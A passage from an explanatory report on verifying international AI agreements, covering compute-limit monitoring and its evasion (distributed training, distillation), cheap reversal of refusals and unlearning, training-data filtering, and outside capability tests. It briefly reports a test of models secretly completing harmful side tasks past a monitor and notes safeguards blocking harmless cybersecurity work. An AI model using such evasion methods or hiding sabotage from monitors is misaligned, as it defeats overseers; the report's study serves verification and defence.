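A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would have to stay hidden during setup and then for another month. With cooling, it would need perhaps one or two megawatts, about as much as a modest factory, so it would probably not stand out in satellite images. Investigators might do better to look for the purchase of the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 1,000 would cost about $31 million, which is a lot for a university but very little for a government.

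At a known site with 100,000 chips, the operator could pass the limit in one working day. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to stop this, and even an inspector who noticed at once could hardly get two governments to agree on a response the same day. To prevent it, inspectors would have to restrict the cables in advance or have some way to stop the chips.

The monitoring would also have to be very accurate. Inspectors could add up all the work a site declares and check whether the remaining chip-hours are enough for a forbidden run, which needs about 694,000. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, so the run would take up nearly a tenth of the total. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would take up less than one per cent, and inspectors who accounted for 98 per cent of the chip-hours could still miss two forbidden runs. Inspectors had a similar difficulty with the waste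 from South Africa's enrichment plant.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that leaving the chips in place makes the breakout time too short. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI, and they hope that strong monitoring and a real willingness to enforce the treaty will be enough.

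Scher and colleagues also set a low limit. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so under the limit companies could no longer train models on that scale. The European Union's threshold, which only triggers extra duties, is ten times higher than this limit. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

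### What a count of operations misses

Governments would limit computation because they can measure it, but they are worried about capability. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could prove that a developer had stayed under a limit, someone would still have to show that the limit kept people safe.

Better algorithms weaken the link between computation and capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in four years, which 16 H100s could perform in 22 days. A laboratory could then use the few chips that the treaty lets it keep unmonitored to train the model that the ban was meant to prevent. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language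 models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

A developer can also spread a training run over many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips have as much computing power as one cluster of 1,000, although slow connections between them would waste some of it. Each site would be within the treaty's limit, so inspectors would have to discover that the sites were working together. Scher and Thiergart think distributed training may force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres.

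A third way around the limit is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one and so benefits from computation that somebody else has already done. Inspectors who count only the operations in the new run will underestimate the computation behind the model. IFP wants American agencies to help companies stop adversaries from copying their models in this way.

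Finally, developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. Daley notes that this can add capabilities without a new training run, so a training monitor may have nothing to detect. Scher and colleagues say that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must also control its use, which requires more invasive monitoring. Their draft is therefore more useful the earlier governments adopt it.

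### Limits on research itself

If better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for training, a limit on computation will not stay effective unless governments also slow the search for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues propose banning some AI research for this reason. Bans on research are much harder to check than limits on computation, because a researcher can work out an idea on a whiteboard.

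*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help. Some, such as whistleblower programmes and international search warrants, are for finding secret projects. Others apply to organisations that admit to doing related work. These organisations might have to register their research plans, for example, or let an AI system read their code and report only suspected violations. Outside auditors could also work at their sites full time, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

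Such measures are plausible partly because few people can do this research. Scher puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Notes to the draft treaty's *Article IX* quote David Luan, who ran an Amazon research laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a leading model. *Article IX* would let inspectors interview researchers and track their jobs and whereabouts. A government could easily misuse that power against people it dislikes, and Scher warns that some of his measures could lead to political repression.

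Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, but often not many. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

Scher has a partial answer to the problem of secret research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory will eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster. If inspectors watch all the big clusters and review the code that runs on them, they can look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. The laboratory might still make a discovery, but it would have trouble using it.

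This doesn't work if the laboratory has a large data centre that the inspectors don't know about, which Scher considers the most difficult problem. The problem gets worse as AI systems take over more of the research. At present a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, and the experts may talk. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate their research fully by 2028. If they are right, measures that depend on watching researchers may be obsolete before governments can negotiate them. Scher is uncertain how easy such a ban would be to verify.

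### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, mainly to avoid being surprised. Each side sends the other regular reports on how it uses its chips. Software good enough to detect an undeclared run from these reports could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable the country's data centres are. A rival could store the reports and analyse them again in five years with better software.

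A government that fears this will disclose less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, as Americans did over underground nuclear tests in 1963. Stricter checks increase the fear of spying, which leads the government to disclose even less. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the new software raises the chance of detection, τ, but also raises F, what the other side could gain by exploiting what it learns.

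Nobody has tested this on AI, and Daley doesn't show that F would rise faster than τ. Equipment that reports only whether a run was over the limit might raise τ a lot and F very little. Daley wants designers to aim for this, and to let the inspected side verify what the equipment collects. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but says that whether this could work against a hostile state is still conjecture. Even if it could, a country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept any monitoring that might make it lose that lead.

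James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) is more dismissive. In a CEPA essay, he calls demands for international agreements premature, "an expression of emotion and concern rather than an effective policy proposal". The essay is undated, but it mentions the first viruses designed with AI as news from "earlier this month", so he probably wrote it in September 2025. He argues that rivals must first see the same danger and agree that it needs a response, and that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss it seriously. He also suspects that China might negotiate just to slow the United States down. He says that in past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

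The point about Chinese unwillingness is somewhat out of date, since China agreed to regular talks in 2026. Lewis's technical objection has held up better. He writes that missile controls can use a rocket's range and payload, but people do not yet understand AI well enough to set lasting thresholds. A limit on FLOP that becomes two thirds less effective every year is a good example.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to China but not signing any agreement. It cites the naval treaties between the world wars. Countries that complied with them planned their fleets around limits that Japan abandoned in 1934. Japan, however, gave formal notice two years before it was free to build, and the other countries could see what it was doing, so they had time to respond. But a country that left an AI treaty with 100,000 chips still running might need only hours to break the treaty's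 limits.

### The case for building the tools first

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter didn't ask for a slowdown.

IFP found the letter's reasoning uneven. It saw good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but thought the dangers were harder to measure. It also complained that "pacing" could mean almost anything, though it agreed that work on verification should begin now. If governments had to make a deal today, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. With better tools, they could restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone.

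The tools would be cheap compared with what AI companies spend. IFP estimates that a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. It proposes that a consortium of government, companies and charities build a data centre designed for verification. It also suggests a contest in which each team gets a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken one.

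The contest seems especially useful because nearly all claims so far about what monitors could detect come from analysis on paper. In 1958, a few more underground test explosions sharply raised the estimate of how many earthquakes seismologists could not identify. A few years of deliberate cheating on small clusters might show whether inspectors could account for 80, 98 or 99.5 per cent of a data centre's work.

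This would not answer Lewis, since tools don't give governments a reason to want an agreement. Governments took decades to agree on a full nuclear test ban that seismologists could already check. But if an accident changed their minds about AI, they might have very little time to invent the tools. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for that ban, and he doubts there will be as much time for AI.

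### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which give the talks different names. Both governments say that the talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the countries will set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the next meeting by November.

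The channel was not yet working by the middle of that month, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before leaving for China that the two sides would also discuss good ways to test advanced models. Shared testing methods could eventually help with verification, but Bessent did not mention limits on training.

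Meanwhile, the United States and China were becoming more divided over chips. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China objected to closed, exclusive groups. Bessent later said Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still get under licence, because China was trying to build its own. If it succeeds, foreign governments will no longer be able to count China's chips from sales records, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories.

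Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that China's official news agency quoted Xi as wanting to keep AI "under human control". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

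Five days later, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the US and China might check each other's promises about AI. They first turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say the methods vary in maturity and that both countries need to trust the research behind them.

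It would be hard to start verification with the Shenzhen agreement, which restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to train whatever they like. To check compliance, an outsider would have to know whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a machine recommended, and the evidence would be in secret military records. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which military actions count as major.

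## Building a model that lacks the capability

Limits on computation restrict a model's capabilities only indirectly. A developer could restrict them directly by building a model, of any size, that lacks knowledge of the dangerous subject. This matters most for open-weight models, which the developer can't take back once people have downloaded them.

A model that gives no useful help with a dangerous virus may still have the knowledge but refuse to share it. Guerra's team found that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove that refusal.

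The developer may instead have tried to remove the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. RMU, a widely used method, adjusts the weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces something like random noise inside the model, while text on other subjects is processed as before. The model then appears ignorant of the subject, but the removal is usually easy to reverse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights.

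A model may also never have learned the subject, because its developer left it out of the training data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a user cannot reactivate a capability that a model never learned. The user can still teach it to the model, however. A model's tamper resistance is how much money, computation and data it takes to add what its developer left out or restore what its developer removed. A model with high tamper resistance has a long breakout time.

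### How filtering works

A developer has to clean the data before pretraining, and there is too much of it for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a two-stage filter. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look in the second stage.

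A classifier, a small model trained to sort text, can then read the remaining documents and estimate how likely each one is to cover the unwanted subject. The developer leaves out those that score above a chosen threshold. This sorting used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training did. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier for their strictest version and left out everything the keyword search had caught, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

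The filtering threshold is a compromise between missing dangerous documents and discarding harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion documents include a million dangerous ones. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will remove 990,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. The model can still learn from the 10,000 dangerous documents that remain. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also discard more ordinary biology. No one knows exactly which documents to look for, either, because researchers have yet to establish which training content produces which capabilities.

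In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words and pieces of words) from the training data instead of whole documents. This method can take two sentences about a disease out of a news story about a war and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and wanted their models to stay good at the rest of biology. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced ability in medicine as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to ability in biology.

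To compare models of different sizes, they measured how well each one predicts text, which is usually reported as loss (the logarithm of the perplexity described earlier, where lower is better). Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models did little better than guessing, and one of them falsely stated that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

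The 7,000 figure measures how much medicine the filter kept from the model, not how hard the filter is to undo. An attacker starts with a model already trained on English and biology and has only the medicine to add. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered one, while the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. The amount needed, as a share of the original training, fell as the models grew.

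### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They then attacked the filtered models with more fine-tuning than any of the earlier studies they compared had used. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to biological threats.

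Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, where random guessing should score 25, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on the remaining questions. They scored no better than chance on a harder version, in which a model can't compare the possible answers. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

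They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Even innocent fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a business customer might do, quickly wore away a rival safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted subjects. The same fine-tuning did not weaken the filtered models' protection.

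A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in front of it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract containing the answer. A model with a search tool could therefore look up what it had never learned. The team partly defends filtering by arguing that a person who can use the same search tool doesn't need the model much. This seems right for a single fact, but less so if a model can combine findings from many papers that its user could not follow. Adding circuit breaking to the filter helped, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts defeated every defence the team tried.

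They also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping this would be harder to correct than ignorance. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

Filtering also suits only some refusals. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and much less well for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. Among the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, it might help with the one on weapons of mass destruction, but it is hard to see which documents a developer could leave out to prevent a model from misleading its regulators.

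### The price of putting it back

A protein language model reads sequences of amino acids and learns to fill in missing ones. Researchers can then use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights of these models. For at least two of them, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, developers left data on many viruses out of training as a safeguard.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such a safeguard lasts. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As in the earlier work, filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations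 in viral proteins by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Performance on other proteins barely changed.

The team then trained the filtered models on the data it had left out, and measured how much computation they needed to match the unfiltered model. For the largest model, matching the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins took 14 to 24 exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), or 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip. At $4 an hour, that cost $47 to $79. Matching its predictions about mutations took only about 5 to 7 exaFLOP.

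These figures are rough. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and scored the largest one at just four points during its recovery, which is why the range is so wide. In one version of the filter, a single family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the damage to the largest model, so the safeguard was uneven even before anyone tried to defeat it. The experiment measures how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how such scores relate to the risk of an attack.

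Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard. They put a single fine-tuning run of the length O'Brien and colleagues used at about $50, and in any case less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable text. Withstanding ten thousand steps is a large improvement on several hundred, but a run of that length is still cheap.

A better defence may be possible. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered text. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to restore the loss as after filtering alone. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, though far less than at medicine.

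In absolute terms, however, the increase was only from about 100,000 tokens to about 2 million. Both figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, and this seems to be largely because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and a model can improve at that partly by learning the papers' vocabulary and style. Exam questions are a stricter test of whether a model has learned the facts. A developer who advertises a tamper-resistance figure should therefore say what the attacker was trying to restore.

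### Far below the monitoring line

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP. The table compares that threshold with the computation used in these experiments. The figures for the language models use the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

| Filtered model | Computation to undo the filter, in exaFLOP | How many times larger the 10²² line is |
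|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | 0.0006 | 16 million |
| The same, with extra suppression during training | 0.013 | 770,000 |
| Protein model, 650 million parameters | 4.1–4.6 | 2,200–2,400 |
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | About 13 | 800 |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 14–24 | 400–700 |

Monitoring large training runs under a treaty would not detect any of this work. Anyone could keep 16 H100s outside a monitored site and use them to restore the largest protein model in about an hour. The draft also forbids training models that existed before the treaty with more than 10²³ additional FLOP. That limit is ten times higher still, and Scher and colleagues meant it only to prevent large modifications. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released the weights of many, so the treaty could not stop people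 from using those weights.

The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, so this isn't really a fault in it. Scher and colleagues set the threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and note that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. To catch someone restoring the protein model, governments would have to watch for jobs that a single chip can finish in half a day, which would mean monitoring almost every advanced chip in the world, including those in universities and small companies.

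Larger models may be harder to restore. Between the protein models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the compute needed rose roughly in proportion to size. If that trend continued, restoring a model would take 10²² FLOP only once it had between one and two trillion parameters, and that much compute would cost only about $33,000. This is a long extrapolation from a few small models, and nobody has published the same experiment on a model anywhere near that size.

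### Weights, data and skill

The price of $47 to $79 covers only computing. The attacker also needs the weights, the missing data, and enough skill to run the training.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost, but still needs good text to train on. The collection they used, together with related collections and test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think high-quality data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless stand-in they used. But if the first attacker shares the data, later attackers won't have to pay for it.

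Data are a weaker barrier for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are already public. But Maiwald and colleagues found that their models became good at modeling a family of viruses mainly by training on data from that family, and that data from other families helped little. So if governments or scientists restricted access to data on the most dangerous viruses, a filtered model might remain poor at modeling them for longer. Such restrictions would protect new data better than sequences that people have already copied.

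Lack of skill is probably the weakest of these barriers for a government and the strongest for an amateur. Restoring a model's knowledge does not give anyone the laboratory practice that the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial lacked.

If the developer keeps the weights closed, outsiders can't fine-tune the model unless they steal the weights or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, so the missing knowledge is much harder to put back. Filtering still helps, because a user who gets past the model's refusals will get little dangerous information from it. A filtered model can still use information supplied to it as text, and O'Brien and colleagues think this weakness could become an advantage, since a developer could connect the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

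The developer, however, already has the weights and the skilled staff that an attacker would have to find. It also had to identify the dangerous documents to filter them out, so it can easily keep copies. If the company or its government decided to break the promise, the breakout time could be only hours for a model like those in the experiments. Filtering therefore gives more assurance that customers and thieves won't gain the capability than that the developer won't restore it.

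### Keeping the capability and restricting access

Developers often prefer to keep a dangerous capability and control who can use it. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic judged that version 5.1, released in September 2026, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The safety of both products therefore depends on the safeguards and on keeping the weights secret.

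The arrangement began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's risky requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which could not reason well enough to carry them out. Anthropic was thus relying on Opus 4.8's inability as a safeguard for Fable 5. The software that sorts the requests sometimes misses risky ones and flags harmless ones. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards still block some harmless cybersecurity work as a precaution, although less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

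A developer that filters virology out of its training data would lose legitimate customers such as virologists. It could train one model with virology and another without, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) say in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that training and running a separate model for every group of customers would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

One proposal is to train a single model with parts that the developer can remove. The model has a large set of shared parameters and a small extra set for each sensitive subject. When it trains on virology papers, the virology parameters always change, while the shared ones change only some of the time. Much of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in parameters that the developer can switch off or delete.

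Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and a rare programming language that stood in for private code. Switching off a subject worked about as well as filtering it out from the start. Training this one model took a fifth of the computation of training five separate filtered models, and the developer could switch the four subjects on or off in 16 combinations. In further tests, the results stayed close to those of filtering as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

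The method may also work better than filtering when the data is sorted imperfectly. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the removed subjects equally well, so a lower score means better removal. Filtering scored 0.85 and the removable parameters scored 0.60. Once the removable parameters have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject seems to change them more than it changes the rest of the model. An earlier paper, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), found a similar effect using a related method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

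There is less evidence on tampering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed subjects with only about half a million tokens, 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect more data would bring back part of the knowledge. They haven't tested the method on the largest models and don't know whether later training to follow instructions would undo the separation. If a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them.

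If the developer deletes the removable virology parameters and then publishes the weights, people who download them get a model that resembles a filtered one. If it instead runs the model on its own computers with those parameters switched off, it still has the whole capability and can switch it back on at once, so it has restricted access to the capability rather than refused to build it.

### Can an outsider confirm what was left out?

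Companies that filter their training data usually reveal little about the filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the public statements of leading developers in 2025, they found several that mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none that gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, how, or how well it had worked. In its account of the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it used several filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", but doesn't name any subject it left out.

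Tests of the finished model can't fill this gap on their own. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, RMU damaged performance on medical questions far more than filtering did, yet an attacker could undo it with only about one and a half times as much text. An outsider who saw only the first result would think the RMU model was much safer. To find out how easily the capability could be restored, the outsider would have to attack the model or learn what it was trained on.

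In 2023, researchers began working on ways to prove the second of these. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that developers save a transcript of each training run, with the training code, the order of the data and regular snapshots of the weights. The developer would give inspectors a hash of each item, a short string that changes if anyone alters the item. Later, a computer cluster that both sides trust would check the transcript against the hashes and rerun parts of the training. It would report whether the developer had passed, without showing the inspectors the data.

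Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this kind of protocol a "Proof-of-Training-Data". A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen, so a verifier can check whether it trained on the declared data at the declared time. The method caught many kinds of cheating in their tests. But verifying a refusal means showing what the developer did not use, and a model can show every sign of having trained on the declared data even if it also trained on something else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how to prove that a model had not trained on particular data as a question for future research. It added that the protocol doesn't work when the data are not fully known in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

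Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, greatly reduced the overhead of keeping the record. Their software fingerprints the weights before and after every step, hashes the data used in that step, and links these records in a chain that is hard to alter afterwards. It also reruns a random sample of steps to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. An undeclared step would break the chain or risk failing one of these checks. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the system added at most 19 per cent to the training time.

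Liu and Sharma say the system can expose a false claim to have withheld data only if the verifier can see both the training data and the model. They designed it to help scientists trust one another's results, and its practical version relies on the developer being unable to tamper with disguised software that runs on the developer's own machines. A government with good engineers and a strong reason to cheat would be much harder to guard against than a scientist.

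Even a perfect record would not settle whether a developer had left out a whole subject. A hash can show whether a particular passage is in the data, but a translation or paraphrase of it has a different hash. A person or trusted software still has to read the data and judge what it is about.

Inspectors could read a random sample of the documents. In the invented example above, an honest developer with a good filter leaves 10,000 dangerous documents among roughly a billion, so a sample of 100,000 would contain about one. If the developer had not filtered at all, a million would remain and the sample would contain about 100, which inspectors could easily tell apart from one. But if a cheating developer filtered properly and then put back 10,000 well-chosen documents, the expected number would rise only from one to two, which could easily be chance. O'Brien and colleagues used fewer than 25,000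 documents to attack their models.

Inspectors would also need permission to examine the data. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give its inspectors restricted access to the data from monitored runs. Companies treat this data as a trade secret, and a state might fear that inspectors would copy the documents the developer had set aside. A trusted cluster that reported only a verdict would reduce both risks, if rival governments could agree on who should build it.

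Cryptographic proofs let an auditor check some claims about a model without seeing its training data or weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a whole training run this way still takes too much computation to be practical for large language models, so its method tests the finished model instead. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well those weights predict it. Generating the proof took about a minute or less for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, although these times cover only some of the model's operations. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a secret model predicts virology papers badly, but could not tell from it whether the developer had filtered the data or only applied RMU.

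Each of these methods also certifies only one set of weights. A developer could train a filtered model, obtain a valid certificate for it, and then fine-tune a private copy on the missing documents. The copy would have different weights and no certificate, so customers could tell it was not the model they had been promised. But outsiders would have no reason to know it existed. At the scale of Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, the fine-tuning would take less than a day on one chip.

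## Outside tests of the limits a developer discloses

An outsider who can't confirm what a developer left out of a model's training data can still test the finished model. A test at that stage comes too late to stop the model from being built, but it can help show whether the developer is right about which side of a threshold the model is on.

Companies disclose these limits in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety test results. A limit may take up only a sentence or two of a long card.

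### The limit on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-2 threshold covers help with new ones, and a model meets it only if it could stand in for rare experts. In a summary of its system cards, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic assumes without proof that Opus 5.5 meets CB-1, because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that it treated the same way. If the assumption is wrong, customers have some unnecessary filters. The disclosed limit is the claim that the model does not meet CB-2. An error in that claim would be much worse, because Anthropic would have released a model that could help invent a weapon.

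The evidence for the limit comes from automated tests and red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. Opus 5.5 did about as well on the tests as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also placed below CB-2. The specialists found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concludes that a model with these weaknesses can't replace scarce experts.

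For automated AI research, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on an internal test made from engineering problems that the company's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 per cent. Outsiders can't run this test, but they can see how far the model's score fell below 85 per cent.

Anthropic also uses the finding about Opus 5.5 to conclude that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 are below CB-2, because they are less capable than models already found to be below it. This saves a lot of testing, but if Anthropic is wrong about Opus 5.5, the evidence for the smaller models weakens too. A smaller model may also be better than a larger one at some tasks. Haiku 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

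### What a tester needs

To check a limit like this, a tester needs the right version of the model. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints, and the one their staff use may differ from the one on sale. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a version without guardrails (METR, 2026).

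Testers need the safeguards turned off because a model that declines a question gets the same score as one that can't answer it. The research organisation SecureBio combines several tests into an index of biological capability. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower on this index than older models from the same family, because their developers added safeguards that block risky questions.

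Even without those safeguards, a model may refuse a task because of its training. Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while an automated monitor watched. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 per cent of the time on one test, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 scored lower partly because it often declined to try, so the 6 per cent understates what it could do.

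Testers also have to work at elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its narrower hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time. Under that cap, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. A tester who kept to the cap would have reported a limit set by the token budget rather than by the model's ability.

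Good elicitation takes time, and tests with human participants take even longer. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices lasted eight weeks and still left a wide range of possible answers. Testers also need expertise, because one who doesn't know biology may miss the errors that the specialists found in Opus 5.5 and overrate the model, or may not know what to ask and underrate it.

Finally, testers need the freedom to publish what they find. If a developer can suppress bad results, good results are weaker evidence, because the public can't tell how many bad ones the developer withheld.

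### What failures can show

One genuine success proves that a model can do something, while a failure shows only that it did not do it that time, with those instructions and tools. Repeated failures lower the highest success rate a tester can reasonably suspect, but never to zero.

Let r be the model's true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

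r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
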